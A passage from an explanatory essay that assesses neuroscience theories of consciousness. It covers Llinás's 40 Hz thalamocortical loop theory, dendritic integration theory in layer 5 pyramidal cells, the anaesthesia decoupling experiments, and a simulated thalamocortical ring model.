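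Newer drugs target T-type channels more selectively. Companies have tested them mainly against essential tremor, a shaking of the hands during movement that may involve rhythmic bursting in the olive and thalamus. Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced in 2024 that suvecaltamide had missed its main goal in a mid-stage trial. In October 2025, Praxis Precision Medicines announced that ulixacaltamide had met its main goal in two late-stage trials. These trials scored how well people managed everyday tasks such as eating and drinking, and people who can do these tasks for weeks on the drug are clearly awake.

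However, a dose that people tolerate leaves some channels working, and the tremor trials did not measure how often relay cells burst. A modest reduction in T-type current may change very little. Mice with no Cav2.1 and only one working copy of the Cav3.1 gene kept about 75% of their T-type current and had as many spike-and-wave discharges as mice with both copies. The trials therefore show only that people stay awake when a drug weakens T-type channels across the brain, which is less than the knockout mice show.

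### Compensation

If mice are conscious, the knockout mice are a problem for any theory that consciousness requires a low-threshold burst mode in relay cells. A defender could reply that the brain compensates for the missing channel. Similar compensation occurs in the olive, where mice that grow up without connexin36 develop a larger calcium current. Other channels or cells might supply whatever the bursts normally contribute. Drugs and adult knockdowns leave less time for compensation, although Timic Stamenic and colleagues still waited at least two weeks between injecting the virus and testing the mice.

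If other mechanisms can compensate for the loss of Cav3.1, the theory would survive only in a weaker form, in which consciousness requires certain dynamics that several mechanisms can produce, rather than that specific channel. An artificial unit could in principle produce those dynamics too.

Deleting Cav3.1 removes one current and its gates from a relay cell, but the cell's membrane potential, h-current, and sodium and potassium channel gates still change over time. These findings therefore don't suggest that a static unit would be enough. Deleting channels one after another could not show that a neuron works without such dynamics, because the action potential itself depends on gates that lag behind the voltage.

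## Llinás's theory of consciousness and what it takes from single cells

Well before the work on Cav2.1 mice, Llinás had argued that consciousness depends on gamma-band activity, and that this activity begins with the channels of single neurons. His 1988 review in *Science*, *The Intrinsic Electrophysiological Properties of Mammalian Neurons*, is an early statement of the underlying idea. He proposes that rhythmic cells can act in a network as oscillators, which set the pace, or as resonators, which respond best to input at a certain frequency. He suggests that these rhythms help produce global states such as sleep, waking and attention.

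Ten years later, Llinás, Ribary, Contreras and Pedroarena (1998) applied the idea to human cognition in *The Neuronal Basis for Consciousness*, locating cognition in the loops between the thalamus and the cortex. The book *I of the Vortex* (2002), first published in 2001, added an account of why animals evolved minds.

### From the cell to unified experience

The theory has four steps.

1. Cells oscillate by themselves. Their channels make the voltage rise and fall, and a cell fires more readily near the crest of the wave than in the trough, so the rhythm affects which inputs get a response.
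2. Loops between thalamus and cortex make the oscillations resonate. Relay cells excite inhibitory cells in layer 4 of the cortex. These inhibit the pyramidal cells, the main output cells of the cortex, about 40 times a second, and the pyramidal cells fire on the rebound. Their fibres run back to the thalamus, where they excite the relay cells directly and inhibit them by way of the reticular nucleus. The relay cells take up the 40 Hz rhythm and send it back to the cortex.
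3. Gamma-band coherence yields unified experience. The sight and the sound of a barking dog engage different loops. When these loops oscillate in step, the animal experiences one dog.
4. The senses modulate this activity instead of creating it.

The 1998 paper divides the third step between two sets of loops. "Specific" nuclei, such as the lateral geniculate, supply the content of experience, and "nonspecific" nuclei near the middle of the thalamus, such as the central lateral nucleus, supply the context. Llinás illustrated the difference for McGowan in *Listening For The Brain's Song* with the example of a pickpocket, who can take your wallet without your feeling it while you bend down to pick up something you dropped. The touch reaches the specific system, but you become aware of it only if the two systems oscillate together. Experiments on mouse brain slices that Llinás and colleagues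 published in 2002 give this some support. Stimulating both kinds of nucleus together at gamma frequency produced a larger response in the cortex than the sum of the responses to stimulating each alone.

The fourth step extends Graham Brown's view of walking to the whole brain. In walking, the spinal cord generates a stepping rhythm and sensation adjusts it. Llinás thinks the brain likewise generates images, which sensation adjusts. His main example is dreams. As a medical student in Bogotá, he met a 19-year-old man with no eyes who described dreaming of his washbasin, his clothes on the chair and the sun on his face. The book also cites people who cannot recognise faces after brain damage, and whose dreams contain faceless people. Both cases suggest that dreaming and perceiving share much of their machinery. They are weaker evidence that the senses only modulate experience, because a dreaming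 brain needs no present input but still draws on years of past input. The blind man had learned about washbasins and sunshine through touch and warmth.

Llinás defines the mind, or "mindness state", as the class of brain states that generate sensorimotor images, which combine what an animal senses with what it might do next. An itch on the back, for example, comes with a location and an urge to scratch. He argues that such images evolved because an animal that moves has to predict where it is going. The larva of the sea squirt swims for a day or less with a brain of about 300 cells, then attaches to a surface and digests most of that brain. In his theory, the self is where the brain's predictions come together. Freeman, in *Action before thought is a key to survival*, quotes Llinás's book, which describes the self as "a vortex without true existence" apart from the common impetus of its parts.

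This account of what minds are for does not mention ion channels, and a robot that moves also has to predict. Ion channels are part of Llinás's claim about how the brain predicts.

### Gamma rhythms in single cells

At first, people did not believe that a neuron's voltage oscillates smoothly without action potentials. Llinás recalls in an autobiographical chapter, *Rodolfo R. Llinás*, that when he lectured on the rhythm of the olive, a friend asked whether it was "60 cycles", the hum of the American mains supply. The gamma rhythms came later, and he describes two kinds of cell that produce them.

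The first is the thalamic relay cell. Pedroarena and Llinás reported in 1997 that small, fast waves appeared in such a cell's voltage when they injected current to hold it at −46 or −43 mV. At −43 mV the waves' dominant frequency was 37.5 Hz. At −40 mV each wave triggered an action potential at its peak, so the oscillation within the cell became a gamma rhythm that it could send to the cortex. Blocking P/Q-type calcium channels abolished the waves, and a calcium-sensitive fluorescent dye showed calcium entering only the dendrites. In a later computer model, the firing rate of the outer dendrites set the frequency of the oscillation in the cell body.

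These cells oscillated only while the experimenter kept them depolarised. In a living brain, that depolarisation would have to come from synapses and neuromodulators. "Intrinsic" therefore means that the cell's own channels set the timing of the waves, although the cell still needs outside input to produce them.

The voltages are also a problem, because relay cells in the visual thalamus of the awake mice described earlier averaged −59 mV at high arousal, 13 mV below the level at which the waves appeared. That average comes from only five cells in one nucleus, and the cells could have briefly reached higher voltages. Synapses might also depolarise the dendrites more than an electrode in the cell body can detect. Still, recordings in slices do not establish that relay cells in awake animals are normally in the voltage range where they generate gamma by themselves.

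The second kind of cell is an inhibitory interneuron in layer 4 of the cortex, with few of the small spines that cover many other cortical neurons. In slices from the frontal cortex of guinea pigs, these cells were often silent when the electrode entered. Depolarising current made them oscillate at 30 to 45 Hz, and the example that Llinás analyses did so at 42 Hz. Some oscillated spontaneously. The cells' axons run up to layer 3 and down to layer 5, so the cells are well placed to spread a rhythm through the cortex.

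The layer 4 cells and the relay cells, the theory's two main cellular supports, produce nearly the same rhythm with different ion channels. Tetrodotoxin stopped the oscillation in the layer 4 cells, and the small waves disappeared before the full action potentials did. In these cells, a persistent sodium current seems to drive the voltage up and a potassium current to bring it down. Relay cells use calcium instead of sodium.

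### Recordings from waking and dreaming people

Llinás and Ribary looked for the rhythm in people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields of the brain's currents from outside the head. *Coherent 40-Hz Oscillation Characterizes Dream State in Humans* (1993) describes their recordings from five healthy adults with a 37-sensor array. The researchers compared waking, deep sleep and REM sleep, played sounds in each state, and filtered the signals to keep activity near 40 Hz. They also recorded the instrument's noise with nobody in it.

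Activity near 40 Hz was strong in waking, just as evident in REM sleep, and much weaker in deep sleep. Sounds reset the rhythm in waking, so that the waves lined up after each sound, but did not reset it in REM sleep. People in REM sleep and deep sleep are both largely cut off from the world, but only those in REM sleep, who are probably dreaming, have strong gamma activity. This fits the fourth step of the theory well. The brain appears to keep up the same activity in waking and dreaming, and the senses can adjust it during waking.

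During waking, the activity appeared over association areas in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. During dreaming, the frontal lobe was nearly inactive and the tip of the temporal lobe was very active. Llinás bases these maps of activity partly on unpublished observations.

The waves also reached the back of the head slightly later than the front. Llinás puts the delay at 5 to 10 ms and suggests that the thalamus could scan the brain from front to back 200 times a second. Sweeps of 5 ms would reach that rate only if they followed one another without a pause. A 40 Hz wave has a new crest every 25 ms, so it would make 40 sweeps a second, with a pause after each.

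The study had only five participants and inferred dreaming from the sleep stage. Eye movements are also a concern, because both waking and REM sleep involve many of them. Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that tiny, involuntary eye movements produce a gamma signal in electrical recordings from the scalp. Sensors outside the head pick up activity in deep structures poorly, so the recordings show a rhythm over the cortex, and the thalamic half of the loop is largely inferred from animal work.

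A better comparison would keep the sleep stage constant. Siclari and colleagues (2017), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, woke people repeatedly and asked whether they had been dreaming. In both REM and non-REM sleep, dreamers had less slow activity in the back of the cortex than people who reported no experience. Gamma-range activity there varied with what the dream was about, but the findings suggest that reduced slow-wave activity is the more general sign of dreaming.

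### Gamma activity without awareness

Gamma activity occurs in unconscious brains, which it should not do if it produced consciousness. In support of the theory, Llinás cites the 1989 discovery by Gray and colleagues that cells in the cat's visual cortex oscillate near 40 Hz in response to a suitable stimulus, but those cats were under anaesthesia. Steriade and colleagues later found fast rhythms in anaesthetised and sleeping cats during the active "Up" phases of the slow oscillation.

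Gamma activity can also fail to follow what a waking person sees. In *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex Do Not Reflect Conscious Perception*, Aru and colleagues (2012) recorded from electrodes on the brains of patients awaiting epilepsy surgery while the patients looked at pictures that were hard to make out. Improving the picture and showing the patient a clear version beforehand both made it easier to see, but only improving the picture increased the gamma response. The response seems to have depended more on the quality of the picture than on what the patient experienced.

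Llinás could reply that his theory requires more than gamma activity in one patch of cortex. Specific and nonspecific loops must oscillate together across much of the brain, and an anaesthetised visual cortex might have the local rhythm without the wider coherence. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory a claim about coordination, which is harder to test. The best support comes from an experiment in which Redinbaugh and colleagues roused monkeys from anaesthesia by stimulating the central lateral nucleus, one of Llinás's nonspecific nuclei, at 50 Hz. But an electrode supplied that rhythm, so if the frequency was what mattered, the rhythm did not have to come from the cells' own channels.

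Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. It predicted that when people looked at an image, areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested this in 256 people in *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* and did not find the sustained synchrony. Llinás's theory concerns different loops and could survive this result, but it needs a comparable test, with electrodes in both kinds of thalamic nucleus while people report what they perceive.

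In 1990, Crick and Christof Koch proposed that synchronised firing near 40 Hz underlies visual awareness, but in 2003 they wrote that they no longer considered it sufficient. Researchers still study gamma rhythms for their role in attention, perception and communication between brain areas, but the evidence does not support treating 40 Hz activity as a signature of consciousness.

Even a perfect correlation between 40 Hz oscillation and consciousness would leave a philosophical objection. In a 2001 review of *I of the Vortex*, Bailey asks why oscillation at 40 Hz should sometimes feel like the taste of apricots when oscillation at 25 Hz feels like nothing. Any theory that identifies experience with a physical process faces some version of this question, but it is more awkward for a theory that singles out a frequency, because 25 and 40 Hz seem to differ only in degree.

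### Gamma rhythms made by networks

A further objection to the first step of the theory is that networks can generate gamma rhythms from cells that have no such rhythm of their own. Whittington, Traub and Jefferys showed this in 1995 in slices of rat brain. They blocked the fast excitatory synapses, leaving inhibitory cells connected mainly to one another, and then excited those cells steadily. The network oscillated at about 40 Hz. When many inhibitory cells fire together, they silence one another, and they can all fire again at about the same time as the inhibition wears off. The rate at which the inhibition decays therefore helps set the frequency.

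In 2009, Cardin and colleagues found evidence for a similar mechanism in living mice. When they used light to drive one class of inhibitory cell in the cortex at gamma frequencies, the local gamma rhythm grew stronger. Driving excitatory cells in the same way mainly strengthened slower rhythms.

Llinás could accept all of this. The 2014 review says that the role of intrinsic properties "must be defined" at the level of cell ensembles, and it acknowledges that synapses can also generate the thalamus's oscillations. The circuit it describes relies on inhibition and rebound. A cell's channels also affect how it behaves in any network, for example by determining how quickly it recovers from inhibition. Resonators, which the 1988 review already included, need an outside rhythm to respond to.

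But the concession weakens the link between single cells and consciousness. The third step, which concerns experience, requires coherent gamma activity, however the brain produces it. If a network of cells without their own gamma rhythm can produce this activity, the first step describes one way of meeting the requirement. An artificial system might then meet it through the connections between its units, provided that the loops have suitable delays or decay times.

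### What non-interchangeability implies

Llinás's principle that different types of neuron are not interchangeable, even with identical connections, might seem to rule out this possibility. An olive cell's after-hyperpolarisation can last as long as ten cycles at 40 Hz, so an olive cell that replaced a relay cell in the loop would still be recovering from its first action potential when the next one was due.

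A complete wiring diagram therefore does not determine what a circuit does. Two networks with the same connections can behave differently if their cells respond differently, so an artificial network that copies only the connections and their strengths may leave out something the brain uses. This much follows from the principle, and the evidence for it is strong.

The principle compares two living cells that behave differently and attributes the failure of the exchange to that difference, so it doesn't require that the missing dynamics come from ion channels. A replacement that responded to every input as a relay cell does would not differ in the relevant way, whatever it was made of. Llinás's own examples support this reading. Relay cells make a gamma rhythm with calcium channels and layer 4 cells make one with sodium channels, but the theory includes both in the same 40 Hz loop. Conversely,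 in some cells of the entorhinal cortex, a sodium-based mechanism similar to that of the layer 4 cells produces a rhythm of only 6 to 12 Hz, because the channels open and close at different speeds.

Llinás points out that calcium entering a cell through its channels also acts as a chemical signal, which can strengthen synapses over the long term. A sodium-based oscillation of the same frequency would not deliver that calcium. A substitute that matched only the voltage might therefore work at first but fail once learning began to matter. Its designer would have to reproduce the calcium's effects as well. The dispute over functional grain is partly about how many such effects are relevant to consciousness.

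Llinás goes further than the principle. The 2014 review ends by calling the brain "not merely a computational entity" and its workings "substrate dependent", and it gives the P/Q-type channel as an example of an ionic mechanism crucial to the brain's function. The evidence is the condition of mice lacking Cav2.1, the gene product that forms this channel. Even setting aside the deletion's many other effects, the mice show only that a mouse brain needs the channel when nothing replaces its function, not that nothing could replace it. Llinás often compares the brain to the heart, which beats without an external signal. But when a heart's pacemaker cells fail and it slows or stops, an electronic pacemaker can take over and keep it beating.

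### Feeling in single cells, and machines

In a 2007 interview with Roger Bingham for The Science Studio, Llinás suggested that feeling begins in the "irritability" of single cells, their capacity to respond to what happens to them. "If our cells don't feel, we won't," he said, just as an animal whose cells couldn't contract couldn't move. This gives him another reason for doubting that a computer could be conscious, one that has little to do with rhythm. He said of feeling that "computation can't do it." He called the idea that desire has cellular elements a hypothesis.

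In a Spanish review of Llinás's book, Becerra Sandoval summarises its view of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as a geometric amplification of a single-cell irritability that nobody yet understands well. Bailey describes neurons on this view as "proto-conscious" and contrasts the view with computationalism, which treats the mind as an abstract property of the brain, as a program is of a computer. In the book's first chapter, Llinás calls it "totally misleading" to describe the brain as hardware and the mind as software, because the two are intertwined in a neuron.

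The interview offers two arguments for tying the mind to cells. One is that local anaesthetics, which block certain channels, can abolish mental functions when a surgeon applies them to the brain. This shows that the human mind depends on the electrical activity of those channels. But the mind would also depend on that activity if it were a pattern that other components could produce, just as a computer's programs depend on its power supply.

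The other argument compares neurons with muscle cells and assumes that feeling adds up as force does. Physiologists can measure the contraction of a single muscle cell, but nobody has measured feeling in a single neuron. Wholes also often have properties that none of their parts have. In Llinás's theory, the unity of experience is one such property, because it arises from coherence among loops and no single cell has it. If unity can arise at the level of the network, anyone who claims that single cells feel has to explain why feeling cannot arise there too.

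Irritability also cannot explain experience by itself, because nearly all living cells respond to their surroundings, including those of plants, to which Llinás attributes no mind. Something about nervous systems must turn irritability into experience, and the obvious candidate within the theory is the coherent activity of the loops. This again raises the question of whether the cells contribute feeling or only produce the activity.

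Llinás has built machines that copy the dynamics. In his autobiographical chapter, he mentions microchips that simulate olive neurons, which he developed with colleagues from Russia and used to control movement. He also told McGowan about a related controller for an underwater vehicle that the US Navy wanted to be fast and intelligent. The controller was an analog device made of oscillating silicon "neurons" that an input could quickly reset. According to Llinás, it was faster and more manoeuvrable than a digital version, and it kept working, though less accurately, when some units failed.

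The vehicle's units oscillate and reset without ion channels, so they reproduce in silicon some of the dynamics the theory starts from, though Llinás did not claim that the vehicle felt anything. An engineer could try to connect such units in loops that resonate at 40 Hz, with one set carrying content and another carrying context. If the resulting machine met all four steps, Llinás's only reason to deny that it was conscious would be the hypothesis about feeling cells, and neither the interview nor the 2014 review proposes an experiment to test it.

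## Bursting layer 5 cells in newer theories of perception

Llinás's theory depends on a rhythm in the loops between thalamus and cortex. A newer group of theories also involves these loops but ties perception to bursts of firing in the large pyramidal cells of cortical layer 5. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, trace the idea back to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who called pyramidal neurons "psychic cells" in 1899. In 1994 Crick and Koch suggested that awareness might go with the firing of the layer 5 cells that burst and send their output beyond the cortex, which they said would be "marvelous" if true.

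### How a layer 5 cell bursts

The body of a layer 5 pyramidal cell lies deep in the cortex, surrounded by short basal dendrites. A long apical dendrite runs from the cell body to layer 1, at the surface, where it spreads into a tuft of thin branches. The basal dendrites mainly receive feedforward signals, which come from the senses through relay nuclei and lower cortical areas. The tuft mainly receives feedback from higher cortical areas and from nonspecific nuclei of the thalamus. This feedback can carry context, such as what the animal expects.

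A signal fades as it spreads along a passive dendrite, so input to the tuft, the part furthest from the cell body, ought to have almost no effect on firing. Channels and receptors in the dendrite make up for the distance:

1. Synapses on one branch of the tuft set off an NMDA spike, a local depolarisation named after the receptors that produce it.
2. One NMDA spike seldom makes the cell fire, but several on different branches can together open L-type calcium channels, which are densest near the point where the apical dendrite first divides.
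3. Calcium enters and keeps the dendrite depolarised for a while. This is a calcium plateau potential, also called a dendritic calcium spike.
4. The depolarisation spreads to the start of the axon and, as Larkum (2013) explains, causes a high-frequency burst of action potentials there.

Input to the base of the cell helps start a plateau by triggering an action potential that travels back up the apical dendrite and depolarises it. The cell therefore tends to burst when input reaches its base and its tuft at nearly the same time. Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues (2015), in *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from such cells and concluded from a detailed model that they are well suited to detecting this coincidence.

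This layer 5 burst needs strong depolarisation, usually in two places. It does not need a period of hyperpolarisation first, as the low-threshold burst of a thalamic relay cell does. Widespread low-threshold bursting accompanies deep sleep, whereas the newer theories connect layer 5 bursts with perceiving something.

Physiologists worked out the coincidence mechanism in brain slices, and it may work differently in living animals. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* (2017) describes an experiment in which feedback reached the cells too late to coincide with the sensory signal. Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, add that action potentials travelling back up the dendrite seem to have little effect on its calcium signals in living animals. They blew air at the whiskers of anaesthetised rats and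 recorded from 25 layer 5 cells. The cell fired once in 89% of responses, twice in 8% and three times in 3%. They also found that synapses from the primary thalamic nucleus for touch were densest about 100 μm below the main branch point, close to where calcium spikes start. Sensory input may therefore depolarise the calcium zone directly, without needing an action potential from the cell body. The burst would still combine several streams of input, but through a different mechanism from the textbook one.

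### Whisker detection in mice

The main evidence that these bursts matter for perception comes from mice that learned to lick when they felt a faint touch on a whisker. Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016), in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, varied the strength of the touch around the mouse's detection threshold. They imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the whisker area of the cortex, and recorded the firing of cell bodies with electrodes. The dendritic signal rose with the mouse's chance of detecting the touch. For touches near the threshold, it also predicted whether the mouse would respond. Layer 5 bursts were more common when the mouse licked, with or without a touch, than when it did not.

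The team then changed the dendrites' activity directly. When they suppressed it with a drug, the mice needed a stronger touch before they responded. When they excited the dendrites with light, the mice responded to weaker touches, but they also licked more often when nothing had touched them.

Layer 5 contains two classes of pyramidal cell, one projecting mainly to other cortical areas and one projecting to structures below the cortex. *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) used mouse lines to study the classes separately. Detection depended almost exclusively on dendritic activity in the cells that project below the cortex. Inhibiting the posteromedial nucleus (POm), a higher-order part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with these cells, also raised the detection threshold.

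These experiments give good evidence that dendritic activity affects whether a mouse responds, but it is harder to establish whether it affects what the mouse feels. In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (2019), Aru, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a mouse that licked without a touch experienced an illusory one, a reading they call bold but highly plausible. However, the mouse could have become readier to lick without feeling anything extra. If some later stage in the brain triggers a lick whenever layer 5 cells produce more than a certain number of spikes, light on the dendrites would raise both hits and false alarms, because it adds spikes on every trial, with or without a touch.

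This worry is more serious because the cells' targets include the striatum and the superior colliculus, which help select and direct movements. The manipulation could therefore have affected the mouse's report instead of its perception. Reward and attention are also possible confounds. The apical dendrites in this part of the cortex develop reward-related signals as mice learn a whisker task. In *Cellular psychology*, Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues link the same cellular mechanism to selective attention and working memory, and a mouse that attends more closely to its whiskers will detect fainter touches. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need a sign of perception that does not depend on a trained, rewarded movement.

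A similar problem affects an older result. Murayama and Larkum (2009) puffed air at a rodent's hindlimb and measured calcium in layer 5 apical dendrites. Compared with the response under anaesthesia, the response was four times as strong in a quiet, awake animal and 14 times as strong when the animal moved its legs after the puff. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020), in *Dendritic Integration Theory*, take the movement as a sign that the animal perceived the puff, and attribute the larger response to the combined effect of being conscious and being conscious of something. But the movement itself could have produced much of the difference.

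### What anaesthetics do to the cell

General anaesthetics remove consciousness and disrupt feedback in the brain while leaving feedforward signals and basic neuronal function largely unchanged. ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* summarises this puzzle, for which Suzuki and Larkum proposed an explanation in 2020. They made layer 5 cells in mice sensitive to light, used a small optical probe to illuminate only the far ends of the apical dendrites, and followed the electrical response down towards the cell bodies.

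In awake mice, the light quickly made the cells fire at a high rate. Under isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, the same light depolarised the tuft, but the signal died out on the way to the cell body and the cells hardly fired. The anaesthetics had decoupled the tuft from the cell body, so feedback to the tuft could not make the cell fire, but feedforward input, which arrives near the cell body, still could.

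Suzuki and Larkum produced the same decoupling in awake mice by inactivating the POm, blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors, or blocking metabotropic acetylcholine receptors. Metabotropic receptors act through a chain of chemical signals inside the cell, so they work more slowly than receptors that are themselves channels. Blocking noradrenaline receptors did not have this effect. The thalamus therefore seems to control whether the top of a layer 5 cell can influence the bottom.

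The mice with an inactivated POm were still awake, so losing the coupling in one region of cortex does not abolish consciousness. If decoupling explains anaesthesia, it must happen across much of the cortex at once. There is some evidence of a widespread change. *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports that several anaesthetics made layer 5 cells in mice fire in synchrony over large distances, that no other type of cortical cell did this, and that the change coincided with the loss and return of consciousness.

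The decoupling is probably not complete. Bast and colleagues studied anaesthetised rats, and their recordings and simulations indicate that input to the apical dendrite still helped turn single action potentials into layer 5 bursts. That input arrived below the tuft, which Suzuki and Larkum illuminated, so anaesthetics may block signals from the tuft but not those from the main branch point. An animal that does not respond under ketamine may also still be conscious, since people given the drug often report vivid, dreamlike experiences, although the xylazine in the mixture makes the comparison uncertain.

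Suzuki and Aru think that sleep decouples the cells too. During the spindles of non-REM sleep, the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells are active in time with the waves but the cell bodies are not. This is suggestive, but it is still unclear whether sleep and anaesthesia share a cellular mechanism, according to *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states* (Seignette, 2026), a paper from the Humboldt University of Berlin, where Larkum works.

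### Dendritic integration theory

Aru, Suzuki and Larkum built these findings into dendritic integration theory in 2020. Earlier theories had tended to attribute the contents of consciousness to the cortex and the state of being conscious to the thalamus. In the new theory, the processes behind both interact inside layer 5 cells. Loops between cortical areas determine what the animal might perceive, and the loop through the nonspecific thalamus determines whether the animal perceives it.

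According to Bachmann and colleagues, conscious perception requires activity to pass from the apical dendrite to the cell body, then to the nonspecific thalamus, and back to the apical dendrites of the same cells. They predict that processing anywhere in the cortex stays unconscious if it does not engage the nonspecific thalamus. Anaesthesia breaks this loop at the dendrite, and damage to the nonspecific thalamus also breaks it.

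Bachmann and colleagues use the time a signal takes to travel round the loop to explain why awareness of a stimulus seems to lag it by at least 100 to 200 ms. This delay would also explain backward masking, in which a second picture, shown in the same place 50 to 70 ms after the first, can remove the first from awareness. The first picture starts activity round the loop, but by the time the signal returns to the dendrites, the cortex is already responding to the second picture, so the feedback benefits the second picture instead. Any theory in which awareness depends on feedback can offer a similar explanation.

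Proponents differ on how much to claim. Aru and colleagues, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Dendritic Integration Theory*, write that consciousness is "heavily influenced by, or possibly even synonymous with" the integration of the two streams. The claim of heavy influence has reasonable support, but the claim that they are synonymous would need evidence that integration is sufficient for experience, which none of the experiments tests. *Burst control* (2021), a modelling study that distinguishes two types of burst in layer 5 cells, describes claims connecting them with conscious perception as exciting but "overreaching".

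It is also unclear whether the thalamus can couple the cells in one small patch of cortex while leaving others uncoupled. Bachmann and colleagues call this the key question. If the coupling switches on everywhere when an animal wakes, it could explain why the animal is conscious but not why it notices one stimulus and misses another.

Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021), in *Apical amplification*, defend a close relative of the theory. They propose that input to the tuft strengthens the cell's message without becoming part of it, just as turning up the volume on a radio does not change the programme. They also give a larger role to inputs from outside the thalamus, including neuromodulators. Existing evidence in people does not distinguish between the two accounts. Fernandez Pujol, Blundon and Dykstra (2023), in *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, modelled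 the magnetic signal that appears when a person becomes aware of a sound. Extra input to the upper layers of the cortex fitted the signal best, as both accounts would predict.

A more basic objection is that cats and rats that have lost their cortex behave much like intact animals, with minor exceptions. If they are conscious, then some consciousness does not need layer 5 cells at all. Suzuki and Aru set this objection aside because at least some kinds of consciousness probably involve the cortex, but that reply limits the theory to those kinds.

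They also argue that their mechanism is compatible with several other theories, including integrated information theory and global workspace theory, according to which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. This compatibility helps the theory gain support but weakens the case that this type of cell in particular matters. If dendritic coupling matters because it lets information spread through the brain, then anything else that spread information in the same way might work as well.

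### A simulated ring of cells

The most detailed test of the theory so far is a computer simulation in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which Aru and Larkum co-wrote. The model has 90 pairs of cortical cells, each with one layer 5 cell and one inhibitory cell, spaced evenly round a ring. A pair's position represents the orientation of the visual pattern it responds to most, and neighbouring pairs differ by 2°. Each of the ten thalamic cells receives input from its own group of nine layer 5 cells and sends output back to their apical dendrites. Excitation in the cortex is mostly local while inhibition reaches further, so active groups of cells on opposite sides of the ring suppress each other.

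Each layer 5 cell has two compartments. The lower one, which stands for the cell body, follows an equation that Izhikevich devised:

C dV/dt = k(V − Vr)(V − Vt) − u + I

Here Vr is the resting potential (−75 mV), Vt is the threshold (−45 mV), k is a constant and I is the input. The variable u acts as a brake on firing. When V reaches 50 mV, the program counts a spike, resets V and increases u. In regular firing, it resets V to −65 mV and adds 250 to u. In burst firing, it resets V to −55 mV, closer to the threshold, and adds only 150 to u, so the next spike comes sooner.

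The upper compartment decides which of these rules applies. With the values that Whyte and colleagues use, its voltage can hold steady only where

I = 37.3(V + 70) − 1200 f(V), with f(V) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(V + 38) / 6])

where I is the input to the dendrite in pA and f(V) stands for the calcium current that sustains the plateau. An input of about 600 pA satisfies the equation at −50 mV, where the right-hand side is 746 − 143, and again at −25 mV, where it is 1,679 − 1,077. The first is the dendrite's resting state and the second is the plateau. (There is a third solution between them, but it is unstable.) Below 539 pA only the resting state exists, and above 647 pA only the plateau does. In between, the dendrite can stay in either, and an action potential arriving from the cell body can push it from one to the other. When the dendrite rises above −30 mV, the cell body can switch to burst firing.

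One more variable, between 0 and 1, represents the coupling and takes the place of the metabotropic receptors. It gives the probability that an action potential reaches the dendrite and that a plateau changes the firing of the cell body. Thalamic spikes raise it, and without them it falls to 37% of its initial value over 800 ms.

To simulate whisker detection, Whyte and colleagues gave some of the cells a 200 ms pulse of current against a noisy background and counted the layer 5 spikes over the next second. They scored a trial as a response if the count passed a fixed criterion. The model responded more often to stronger pulses, following an S-shaped curve as the mice did. When they imitated the experimental manipulations in the model, its responses shifted in the same directions as the mice's.

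| Manipulation | Detection threshold in mice and model | Main cause in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting the apical dendrites | Lower | Dendrites closer to a plateau |
| Inhibiting the apical dendrites | Higher | Dendrites further from a plateau |
| Inhibiting the higher-order thalamus | Higher | Weaker coupling within each cell |

They then used the same cells and connections, with different input, to simulate binocular rivalry. When a person's two eyes see different patterns, such as stripes at right angles, the person usually sees one pattern for a few seconds, then the other, although neither picture changes. In the model, the group of cells for one pattern starts bursting, which input from the thalamus helps sustain, and silences the other group. A slow potassium current gradually weakens the dominant group. Cells in the other group then fire a few single spikes, recruit the thalamus,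 begin to burst and silence the first group. At any moment, about 54% of the cells in the dominant group are in the bursting state.

The switching follows rules that also hold for people. When Whyte and colleagues weakened one of two equal inputs, the stronger pattern's dominance periods lengthened from about 3 seconds to 6.5, while the weaker pattern's shortened only to about 2. When they strengthened both inputs, switches became more frequent, rising from roughly 8 to 15 a minute, except at the weakest input.

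### What the simulation supports

Some of this agreement came from the model's design. Whyte and colleagues chose the reach of the inhibition so that one group would win, and added the slow potassium current so that the winner would change every few seconds, as in people. The rules about stimulus strength are a fairer test, but older models of rivalry without dendrites or a thalamus also reproduce them. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that a much coarser model, tracking only each group's average firing rate, would describe the switching well, and that thalamic control of layer 5 bursts is "not strictly speaking necessary" for this. They need it to predict what happens when an experimenter manipulates the cells.

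Testing those predictions could strengthen the case for the model. Using light to excite the apical dendrites of the cells for one pattern should make that pattern dominate for longer, and using a drug to inhibit them should make it dominate more briefly. The visual fields of a mouse's two eyes overlap too little for the usual rivalry experiment, but mice can view moving plaids, which people see in two alternating ways. A failed prediction would count against the mechanism, but a successful one wouldn't show whether the mechanism controls experience, attention or the decision to respond.

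Whyte and colleagues define awareness in the detection task as a spike count that an ideal observer could read, and in rivalry as one group firing at least 5 Hz faster than the other for more than 250 ms. These definitions let them compare the model with animals and people, though nobody claims that the model is aware. They call the result a first step towards testing whether activity in these loops is a necessary part of perceptual awareness.

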